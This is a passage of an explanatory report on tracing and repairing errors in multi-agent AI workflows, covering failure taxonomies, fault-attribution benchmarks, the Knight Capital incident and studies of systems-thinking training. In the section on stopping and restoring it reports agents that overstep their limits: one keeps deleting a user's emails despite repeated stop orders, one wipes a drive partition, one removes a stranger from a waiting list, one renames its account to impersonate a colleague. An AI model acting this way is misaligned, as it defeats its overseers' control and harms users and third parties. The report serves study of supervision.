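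Errors also spread unnoticed outside research collections. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a different team (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 overlapping types. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Most of these were single outputs that looked right, such as a consultancy's report with invented references. In the other 38, the agent was working largely on its own and could carry the error into later steps. For example, the coding agent of the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The incidents come from news reports and public databases, so the counts don't show how common such errors are.

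### MAST, a list of failure types

Giving a failure a name is a common way to start a diagnosis. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide the best-known set of names for systems of several agents. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | One type of failure | Possible example in the shop |
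|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys part of its task | Step three ignores the time limit for returns |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information that another needs | Step one reads "including tax" but passes on only the number |
| Task verification | A check approves a wrong result | A checker confirms 144 euros because the arithmetic is right |

The last two rows could both describe the jacket refund, since one run can fail in several ways. The supervisor therefore can't tell from a label what to repair.

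Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but these runs began with five different kinds of fault. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invented fact in another 16, a garbled hand-off in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. The verifier approved something wrong in all 44, but it would have had to look in different places to notice each kind of fault. The label is still useful for counting. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that verification failures strongly predicted whether a run would fail, so a team that sees many of them has reason to examine its checks.

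### Who&When, a test of finding the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When collection to test whether a language model can locate the fault by itself. The collection, presented in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The model must name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would make the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

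Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the runs, or nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models did much worse. The best early method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have scored about 21% and 12%, averaged the same way.

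Those figures are now history. These are some of the strongest results from 2026:

| Test | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs of a hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs of automatically built systems | Adaptive Influence Graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

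The figures come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *DeFA* (2026). The automatically built systems do better mainly because their runs have at most ten steps. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

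Who&When Pro is a newer and easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), it consists of successful runs that failed after one error was planted in each. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but a single error in an otherwise sound run is probably easier to spot than the interrelated mistakes in a natural failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because methods already score close to the maximum on them.

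A supervisor could use such a tool to decide where to start reading. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the labelled step in 72% of the Who&When runs, which considerably reduces the reading in a log of 100 steps but hardly reduces it in a log of eight.

Some scores for locating the step that caused a failure mean less than they seem to. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. On their data, a rule that always blames the last step agrees with the labels 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by giving up too early. No single action had put the goal out of reach, so the label went to the point where the agent gave up, near the end of the run. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to see whether some step had made success impossible,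 they found such a step in only 66. For the other 530, a supervisor would do better to ask what the agent should have done but didn't.

People don't always agree on the step either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators looked for the earliest point at which someone could have acted on a fault, and all three chose the same point in 74% of cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on customer-service runs of about 29 steps, but less on coding runs of about 120. The Who&When labels can also overlook the effect of a content filter. Wang and colleagues found that in 21 of the 25 runs where a filter led the surrounding software to issue the answer, the agent labeled as responsible was one the filter had not stopped.

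### Working back along the dependencies

The most direct way to search by hand starts at the failure and follows the data backwards. For the jacket, it goes like this:

1. Start from a result that is certainly wrong. The payment record shows 120 euros and the refund is 144.
2. Find the step that produced it and list what that step used. Step four used a price of 120 and a tax rate of 20%.
3. Compare each input with what the step assumes about it. The tax rate is right for jackets. The price should exclude tax, and this one includes it.
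4. If an input doesn't fit, go to the step that supplied it and repeat. If all the inputs fit and the output is still wrong, the fault is inside the step.
5. Correct the suspected fault in a copy of the workflow and run the case again. If the refund comes out at 120, the search is over.

Step one met its specification, so the tax error traces to the hand-off between steps one and four. The supervisor can skip steps two and three because neither handled the price.

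Comparing the two sides of each hand-off matters more than inspecting each side alone. *DeFA* gives an example from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Another agent replaced it in the top ten with *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below it, and counted five shared films instead of six. The table was correct and a later step reported the count unchanged, so only comparing the table with the count shows where the error entered.

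Automatic methods also gain from following dependencies. DeFA first draws one graph of which steps used which earlier results and another of how errors spread through them. Without the two graphs, its accuracy in finding the exact step fell from 52.7% to 36.4%. Liao and colleagues also work backwards from the failure, then go through the relevant steps in order and mark where an error appears, spreads, changes or disappears. Finally, a language model judges whether repairing each suspected step alone would have rescued the run. It does this without running anything again, which may be one reason the method still misses two-thirds of the steps in the hand-built system.

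The backward search follows only the links that existed in the run, so it misses results that no later step used. The supervisor has to look for these separately by comparing the trace with the map.

### Halving the chain

If a chain is long and nobody has mapped its dependencies, the supervisor can halve it instead. Suppose a workflow has 16 steps, the input was right and the final result is wrong. The supervisor checks the result after step eight. If it is already wrong, the fault lies in steps one to eight, and otherwise in steps nine to sixteen. Each further check halves what is left. If step six is at fault, the search looks like this:

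| Check after step | Result | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Wrong | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Right | 5 to 8 |
| 6 | Wrong | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | Right | 6 |

Sixteen steps need four checks because 2⁴ is 16. In general, n steps need about log₂ n checks, so 1,000 steps need only ten.

Halving the log works only if the supervisor can tell whether the work is still correct at the midpoint. When a language model does the halving, it usually reads the log and judges which half contains the mistake. If its first choice is wrong, it discards the half it needs. Four judgements that are each right 80% of the time would all be right in only 41% of searches. In *DeFA*'s comparison on Who&When, one model found the exact step in 31.5% of runs by halving and 17.9% by reading the whole log at once. Tracing dependencies with the same model did considerably better than either method.

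Even a careful check can miss an interaction error. In the jacket refund, a supervisor who checks the price after step two finds 120 euros, which matches the receipt. The amount is wrong after step four, so halving identifies step four as the source. If an engineer then stops step four from adding tax, the jacket refund will be correct. But if another customer's message quotes the price before tax, the shop will now refund that customer too little. At the midpoint, the supervisor should check both that the value is true and that it fits what the next step that uses it assumes.

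### When halving misleads

Halving relies on there being a single fault that produces an error every time, and on that error staying visible in later steps. If there are two faults, the supervisor can find and repair one and the run will still fail. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure in 26 of their 95 runs. A failed retest is therefore not enough reason to undo the repair, because the supervisor may just need to search again for another fault. Two errors can also cancel out for a while. For example, a price that is too high and a discount that is too large may give a believable amount at the midpoint and a wrong one later.

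Intermittent faults are hard to trace by rerunning the workflow. Suppose a fault in step one of 16 appears in only half of all runs. A binary search takes four checks, and all four should show an error, but each has an even chance of looking fine, so the search succeeds only about 6% of the time. Running every check five times raises that to 88% but takes 20 runs. If the saved trace of a failed run includes the results of each step, searching it is better because the error is certain to be present.

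When a workflow has a feedback loop, the fault may lie in an earlier run. Suppose step three approves a claim that it should refuse, because last weekend's job made the eligibility rule too lenient. Halving this week's run leads to step three, which applied its rule correctly, so the supervisor has to search across weeks. If the shop has kept the last 16 weekly versions of the rule, and the current one is wrong, four checks will find the first bad one. This assumes that the rule went wrong in a particular week. If it became a little more lenient every weekend, the first bad version depends on how much leniency the supervisor accepts, and it makes more sense to look at what the job learns from.

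### Stopping, restoring and compensating

Finding and correcting the fault protects future refunds, but damage that has already happened needs separate treatment. Three actions are easy to confuse here. Stopping the workflow keeps it from doing more harm. Restoring returns the workflow's own data to a correct state. Compensating means taking a new action to make up for an effect that nobody can undo.

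Each of them can fail, as incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* show. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. A Google coding agent meant to clear one project's temporary files deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, leaving almost nothing to restore from. Another agent, while trying out a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not give the place back. The only remedy left was to compensate the stranger, who had never dealt with the agent or its user.

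Agents rarely repair their own errors thoroughly. Wang and colleagues found that the agent responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 failed runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses completely removed the wrong state. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form.

Restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. These figures probably overstate how often restoring is enough, because in 92 of the runs no agent changed a shared or outside system, so there was hardly anything to compensate for.

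Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept its false name.

In the shop, correcting the hand-off leaves most of the damage in place. Suppose the tax error lasted long enough to affect 1,000 refunds, and that the weekly job took the inflated amounts as a sign of abuse and tightened the rule for jackets. The supervisor would then face this list:

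| Problem | What to do | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow may overpay again | Hold payments on taxed items and suspend the weekly job | Stopping |
| Steps one and four disagree about tax | Change one of them, then test both kinds of price | Correcting the fault |
| The weekly job learns from inflated amounts | Add the correct amount to each affected record | Restoring |
| The eligibility rule is too strict | Rebuild it from the corrected records | Restoring |
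| Customers have been overpaid | Ask for the money back or write it off | Compensating |
| Customers with valid claims received refusals | Reopen their cases | Compensating |

If the supervisor rebuilds the rule before correcting the records, the job will learn the same wrong rule again. The corrections must also leave the history intact, because the shop did pay 144 euros for the jacket and the accounts have to show that. The job needs a second figure that shows what the refund should have been.

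To find all the affected cases, the supervisor traces forwards from the fault through everything that used the wrong price or the rule that came from it. The refused customers are easy to forget because they appear in no list of overpayments, but they may matter most. Recovering 24 euros from each of 1,000 customers could bring in up to 24,000 euros, but sending the letters and annoying customers may cost the shop more than that. A customer whose valid claim for 120 euros was refused has a much better reason to expect the shop to act.

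### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a fault in ordinary software that involved no AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order. Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It wrote new code to take part in a trading programme for retail customers that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open.

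The new code reused a flag, a marker on an incoming order that switches a function on. Years earlier, the same flag had switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete, which did no harm as long as nothing switched it on.

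In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code onto only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. When the market opened, seven servers processed the flag correctly. The eighth still had the old code, which used the flag to start Power Peg, and it kept sending out small orders. As with the price in the refund workflow, the same value had different meanings at the sender and the receiver.

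From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. As in most of the 95 agent runs, evidence of the problem was available before the harm began, but nobody at Knight acted on it.

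Knight's staff then looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers now interpreted it as the eighth did and started running Power Peg too. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible repair, and the old code had run for years without trouble, but Knight had changed back only the servers' side of the hand-off, not the orders sent to them. Comparing the eight servers would have shown that the one behaving differently was the one without the new code.

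The order also faults Knight for having no procedures to guide its staff when something went seriously wrong. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control that could stop the orders. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while staff searched for the cause, so disconnecting the system first and diagnosing it afterwards would have been far cheaper.

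Stopping would still have left Knight with the trades it had already made. By the end it held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Fixing the code could not reverse those positions. Knight had to close them through further trades, and it lost the money doing so.

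## Measuring and teaching systems thinking

A company that wants supervisors who can trace an error through a workflow can hire people who already reason well about systems or teach its current staff. It needs a test that predicts job performance if it hires, or evidence that a course helps people with more than its own exercises if it teaches. Much of the research concerns one part of systems thinking, how quantities accumulate. Educated people are surprisingly bad at understanding this, though some improve after a few weeks of teaching.

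### Twelve minutes in a department store

Researchers use "stock" to mean a quantity that builds up or drains away, and "flows" to mean the rates at which it fills and empties. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain control its flows. In the refund shop, the wrong refunds in the record are a stock that grows with new mistakes and shrinks with corrections.

In 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman gave graduate students graphs of the water entering and leaving a bathtub and asked them to sketch the water level. The students averaged 83% on the simplest pattern, but fewer than half got a slightly harder one right. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) used a problem that requires no drawing. Participants see how many people enter and leave a department store each minute, then say when the most people entered,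 when the most left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

One version covers twelve minutes. The last two columns below are the solution, which participants did not see:

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
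| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest around minute 7, when the two flows are equal. It is emptiest at the end, with 12 fewer people than at the start. Neither answer depends on how many people were inside at first. Finding the fullest point on a graph requires no addition, because it is where the two lines cross. The tempting wrong answers are minute 2, when the store fills fastest, and minute 9, when it empties fastest.

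Cronin and colleagues first gave a 30-minute version to 173 students on a graduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95% could say when the most people entered and left, so they could read the graph. Far fewer could say when the store was fullest or emptiest, and the results for the shorter version, which a later class took, were not much better:

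| Version | Students | Right about fullest | Right about emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, line graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| 12 minutes, line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |

People did best with the bar graph, but its advantage over the line graph could be due to chance. A more familiar story didn't clearly help either. When 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw the same numbers in a story about a store, a bathtub or two moving cars, only about a quarter answered the two harder questions correctly. But each story had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

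### Incentives, feedback and an easier problem

To test whether students did poorly because they weren't trying, Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all their answers were right, but otherwise had to stay for up to an hour. On the first attempt, 16% were right about the fullest minute and 13% about the emptiest, compared with 19% and 22% in a group without the incentive.

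The students with the incentive also learned which answers were wrong, but not why. Of the 27 who had missed the fullest minute, four got it right on the second attempt. Cronin and colleagues conclude that feedback did not raise the success rate. Their conclusion fits the second attempt better than the third, when nine of the remaining 23 succeeded. Some may have found the answer by elimination, because any answer within a minute of the right one counted. About one in six students never solved the problem.

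An even easier question had a similar result. A store starts empty, then ten people enter and five leave every minute, so the number of people inside after each minute is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 students, 18 got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5 for every minute. None of the 18 could then say when the store was fullest in a slightly harder problem, while about half of those who had counted correctly could.

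In the last experiment, 282 MIT students drew the number of people in the store over time. Forty-six percent drew it wrongly, and 71% of that group copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between inflow and outflow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls with its inflow.

The same assumption could lead a supervisor to mistake a fall in new errors for a recovery. Suppose 30 wrong refunds enter the shop's record in one week, 20 in the next and 10 in the third, while staff correct five a week. After three weeks, the record contains 45 more wrong refunds than before, even though new mistakes have fallen by two thirds. The weekly job learns from the whole record, including those 45.

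### How much of the failure comes from the format

Helen Fischer, Christina Degen and Joachim Funke argued in 2015 that the wording and graphs in stock-flow problems cause much of people's failure to solve them. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* describes an earlier experiment in which 277 people aged 18 to 75 solved these problems in several formats. About 80% answered correctly when the problem was purely verbal, and small changes, such as stating the initial stock, also reduced errors. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* reports that people answered better when pictures showed each flow as an amount per unit of time.

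Some of the MIT results support this view. With the line graph, 44% of the wrong answers about when the store was fullest named the minute when it was filling fastest, compared with 3% with the table, where that minute doesn't stand out. In every format, around half or more of the people who got this question wrong said the answer couldn't be determined. They may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start, in which case stating the number would help them.

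Other results are hard to explain by the format. Students did no better with written sentences than with the line graph at MIT. Half the students failed the question with ten people entering and five leaving, even though the instructions gave the starting number and the arithmetic was trivial. The graph that students drew at MIT also had a dot marking the starting number.

The 80% and 47% figures came from different people solving different problems, so they don't settle the dispute. It seems likely that a clearer format helps many people and that a sizeable minority fails in any format. The finding about format may be more useful to a shop. Reports usually count new mistakes per day or week, which are flows. If the shop also displays the total number of wrong refunds in the record, its supervisor doesn't have to work out that total from the flows, which is the step people find hard.

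### The beer game

Unlike the store problem, the beer game involves decisions and delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain, but nobody supervises the whole. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman analysed 11 games played by 44 MIT students and business executives.

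Every player starts with 12 cases of beer, and customers buy four a week. In week five, demand rises to eight a week and stays there. Only the retailer sees this, and the players may not discuss their plans. Beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. The team with the lowest total cost wins the money the players have staked.

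Sterman compared the teams with a computer that followed a simple ordering rule and had no more information than the players. On average, the teams' costs were ten times as high as the computer's. When their stocks ran out, the teams ordered more and more. The average player fell 35 cases behind on deliveries, then a few weeks later had 40 more than they could sell quickly. The factories' weekly orders peaked at 32 cases on average, although customers never bought more than eight a week.

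The ordering rule that Sterman fitted to the players' decisions is

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

where a is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of both is 1. The players' average for b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two thirds of the beer on order into account.

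The effect is large even for one player. Suppose someone is 12 cases short and tries to make up the whole shortfall every week. A player who counts all the beer already on order asks for 12 extra cases once, while one who counts only 34% of it asks for 12, then about 8, 5 and 3 more in the following weeks. By the time the first 12 arrive, the second player has ordered about 29 extra cases. The supplier sees a surge in demand and over-orders in the same way, on a larger scale.

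Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had produced. Uncertainty about customer demand doesn't explain the swings either. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung more widely further up the chain when every player knew the range of possible demand and how likely each level was.

A refund supervisor who keeps tightening the audits because the accounts run late makes the same mistake. But the comparison is imperfect because beer game players control one link and can't talk to the others, whereas a supervisor with a map and a trace can see most of the chain. Sterman also discarded 37 of 48 games because of errors in the players' records, so the remaining teams may have been more careful than most.

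### What the tests predict

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to measure systems thinking. On the Systems Thinking Scale, which Mary Dolansky and colleagues developed for health care, people rate how often they do things such as look for recurring patterns when they want to improve something. In a scenario test, people respond to a description of a complex problem, such as a shrinking lake, and raters score the causes, side effects and feedback loops in their answers.

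*Comparing Self-Report Assessments and Scenario-Based Assessments of Systems Thinking Competence* (Kirsten Davis and colleagues, 2023) found no significant relationship between engineering students' scores on the two kinds of assessment. If both measured the same skill, students who scored well on one would tend to score well on the other. A self-report questionnaire is the weaker choice for selecting supervisors, because people who don't notice the links between steps can't tell how many they miss. A scenario test at least requires some analysis, but it gives higher scores for listing many possible connections, while a supervisor has to find the one that is wrong.

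In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker tested whether stock-and-flow problems predict how well people manage a stock. At a German business school, 79 students solved five sets of problems, including a version of the store task, and averaged 49%. They also ran a simulated factory for 26 weeks, deciding each week how many pump bodies to start making. Production took three weeks, and late deliveries drove customers away. Of the 72 students with usable results, 33 had higher costs than a rule that copied each week's incoming orders.

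Students who understood accumulation better had lower costs. The correlation was about 0.31, so their scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in cost. When Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and for grades in business and economics courses, the link shrank by about two thirds and could have been due to chance.

That doesn't prove that understanding accumulation is useless, because only 63 students had complete data and the adjusted estimate is very imprecise. Compared with a score of zero, a perfect score might go with costs anywhere from about 290,000 euros lower to 140,000 euros higher, when an average player's costs were around 200,000. The test may also be a poor measure of that understanding, since the correlations between its five parts ranged from 0.03 to 0.36, which is low for problems that are supposed to need the same insight.

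Simulations have the best evidence of a link to job performance. In a 2011 study by Daniel Danner and colleagues, 158 employees each ran a simulated clothing company for twelve simulated months. Those whose companies did better tended to get better job ratings from their actual supervisors and to do better in a second simulation. A good result may reflect general intelligence and business sense as much as systems thinking, though the difference may not matter to an employer choosing between applicants.

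None of these tests covers the refund workflow's tax error. That error involves no accumulation, so someone could solve every store problem and still approve 144 euros, though they would be better prepared for errors that build up through the weekly job. A test for supervisors would need questions about both kinds of error, such as how a change to step one would affect the next refund and the weekly job. No general test can include that question, because the answer depends on how the steps of this workflow connect.

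### Courses in system dynamics

System dynamics is the study of stocks, flows, feedback and delay, usually with computer models. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (2010), Sterman tested a half-term MIT course of eleven 80-minute sessions. Two sessions and one of the five assignments were specifically about stocks and flows. In the ninth session, 167 students used graphs of people entering and leaving a store to draw the number inside over time. Sterman compared them with the 282 students who had done the same task on the first day of the previous year's course.

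The share of wrong answers was 25% after teaching and 46% without it. That is a difference of 21 percentage points, or somewhere between 12 and 30 once chance is taken into account. The gain depended on the difficulty of the problem:

| Flows in the problem | Wrong without teaching | Wrong after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between them is constant | 21% | 15% |
| The difference changes at a steady rate | 46% | 15% |
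| The difference changes at a varying rate | 64% | 41% |

The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell from 33% to 13%. That is a substantial drop for so little teaching, but Sterman did not assign students to the course at random. Still, the two classes had the same instructor and were similar in age, education and experience, so a large hidden difference between them is unlikely.

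Students who had solved the store problem on the first day did no better in the ninth session than those who hadn't. Sterman takes this as a sign that the later results reflect what the course taught rather than skill students already had. It could also mean that a single problem measures the skill poorly, since each student drew only one graph.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Sterman's review describes a 90-minute crash course by Kainz and Ossimitz and three experiments by Pala and Vennix, and finds problems with nearly all of them:

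| Study | Task | Right before | Right after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kainz and Ossimitz | Simplest bathtub | 36% | 54% | Only 64 of 94 students took the second test |
| Pala and Vennix | When the store is fullest | 38% | 60% | The same problem both times |
| Pala and Vennix | Stock in a factory | 81% | 73% | The same problem both times, no control group |

In the store experiment, students on a research methods course also improved, though by less, which suggests part of the gain came from seeing the problem twice. The system dynamics students then did worse on the factory problem after a full semester, and showed no significant improvement on a problem about climate change.

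The MIT course also taught causal loop diagrams and had students build simulations, so Sterman's result doesn't show which part helped. To find out whether the diagrams add anything, a researcher would have to teach them to only one of two otherwise identical groups.

Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez ran a more controlled test of simulation in 2012. They asked people what emissions would stabilise the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which is a stock like the water in a bathtub. They randomly assigned people to solve the problem on paper straight away or to use a simulator first. Those who used the simulator first made significantly fewer of the usual mistakes. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the simulator caused the improvement, although the simulator and the paper test used the same problem.

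### From the taught task to a new system

Most of these gains are on problems very similar to those in the lessons. A supervisor needs transfer, the ability to apply what a course taught to a system that looks different. For example, someone who has learned how bathtubs fill and drain has to recognise without prompting that a refund record also has inflows and outflows.

Gonzalez and Wong (2011) found in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy* that people made fewer errors after comparing problems whose stocks behaved in the same way, but how much this helped depended on whether the problems also looked alike on the surface. This suggests that a course for refund supervisors should use refund records as examples rather than rely on bathtub problems.

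Sterman's study incidentally tested the beer game, a popular teaching tool. Most of the MIT students had played it about a year earlier, and they did no better on the store problems than those who hadn't. The game teaches more than accumulation, so it may have helped in ways these problems don't measure. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an afternoon of playing the game prepares people for a different system a year later.

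Another study in Sterman's review tested whether trained people can run an unfamiliar system. Jensen asked students to keep the rabbit and fox populations steady in a simulation. System dynamics students succeeded about as often as engineering students and first-year students at other universities. The study had only 47 participants, and the groups differed in many other ways, so it can't rule out a benefit from the training.

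Sterman leaves open whether students can apply the principles where nothing in the situation suggests a stock, and how long the skill lasts. Students took the second test in the same classroom, only a week after the assignment on stocks and flows was due, but a supervisor may go a year before encountering a feedback loop that matters.

### The claim that AI makes systems thinking more necessary

MIT xPRO, the part of MIT that sells online courses to professionals, published *To Lead in an AI-Driven Workplace, Learn to Think in Systems* in 2026. The article argues that AI takes over narrow tasks and leaves people responsible for larger workflows. As companies rebuild their processes around AI, they connect data, systems and teams that used to be separate, so a small change in one place can affect the rest. People therefore need to understand how the parts influence one another.

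The first half of this argument is plausible, as the refund workflow illustrates. The article cites no test of the second half, that learning systems thinking in general makes people better at such work. Even if a job requires someone to understand the links in a workflow, a general course may not be the best way to learn them. To catch the tax error, a supervisor needs to know that step four requires a price without tax, and could learn this from a table of hand-offs without learning systems-thinking terms such as "stock".

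Knowledge of the specific work may also matter more than general systems thinking. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. In Strohhecker's study, a student's understanding of accumulation added little predictive power beyond intelligence and course grades. Neither study compared general systems thinking with knowledge of a particular workflow, so they are only weak evidence about which one an employer should pay for.

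None of these studies links systems-thinking scores to the supervision of AI workflows, because the stock-and-flow and beer-game experiments involved no AI agents and the experiments on reviewing agents' work did not measure systems thinking. Researchers could give supervisors a stock-and-flow test and a scenario test, then count how many interaction errors each person finds in a set of traces that also includes correct runs. If the correlation between test scores and errors found were as strong as the one Strohhecker found before adjusting for intelligence, a study of about 85 supervisors would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding out whether the tests predict anything that intelligence and knowledge of refunds don't would take several times as many supervisors.

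## Training supervisors by practice on planted faults

General courses teach people about stocks and flows but leave them to find the errors in their own workflow. A more direct method is to let supervisors practise on runs with planted faults. The trainer knows what is wrong with each run and can tell trainees what they missed. Much of the evidence for such practice comes from chemical plants, electronic equipment and office software, so applying it to a refund workflow requires some extrapolation.

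### An old dispute about theory

Trainers have long disagreed about whether understanding how a system works helps people find its faults. In 1977, Shepherd and colleagues compared three ways of teaching people to diagnose failures in a chemical plant from its control panel. One group only practised on examples, another also heard how the plant worked, and a third learned diagnostic rules. A typical rule was that a high level in a vessel and a low flow out of it point to a failed pump or a closed valve. All three groups did about equally well on failures they had practised. On new failures, the group with the rules did best, and explaining the plant without teaching rules gave no clear advantage.

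Other early studies also cast doubt on the value of theory. In 1959, Williams and Whitmore tested electronics technicians straight after training and again three years later. The technicians knew more theory at the first test but were better at finding faults at the second. They had done three years of repair work in between, so this doesn't mean theory did any harm, but knowing the theory was clearly not enough.

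In 1985, Morris and Rouse reviewed the research on troubleshooting and concluded that teaching theoretical principles is not an effective way to train troubleshooters unless trainers also either tell people how to use the principles or give them tasks that force them to.

Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that "theory" can mean. Domain knowledge covers general principles, such as the laws of electricity. System knowledge covers what each part of a particular system is for and how the parts affect one another. They regard domain knowledge as necessary but not sufficient, and describe system knowledge as the main difference between experts and novices. In the shop, a supervisor could have thorough domain knowledge of tax law and still not know that step four adds tax to whatever price it receives.

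Jonassen and Hung also cite a study of radar repair in which novices focused on the power supply and the physical layout, while experienced technicians followed the flow of information. Trainees in the shop should likewise learn to follow the price instead of reading the steps in order.

### When knowing the device helped

The control-panel experiments mentioned earlier, in which people learned to operate a box of switches and lights, show in more detail when system knowledge helps. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people ten procedures for making a light flash. Half first learned that the panel controlled a spaceship's weapon, and how energy flowed from one component to the next.

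This group took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the others. In later tests it used a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67%. But learning about the device took 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so the only net benefit was in what people remembered and worked out afterwards.

Learning about the device also failed to help with one fault that required a simple inference. An indicator showed that the main energy store was working, but the weapon did not fire, so the weapon itself had to be broken and trying the backup store was pointless. A week after training, only two of the 18 people who had learned about the device handled this correctly, and four of the 19 who hadn't. Most people tried the backup anyway. Kieras and Bovair suggest that they had merged the procedures into one habit of trying the other store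 whenever something went wrong.

In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first attempt at the malfunctions, those who knew how the device worked tried about nine actions per malfunction and the others tried 23. By their last attempt, both groups needed about eight. Trial and error eventually worked because pressing a wrong button had no consequences, but it would be expensive in a workflow that pays out money.

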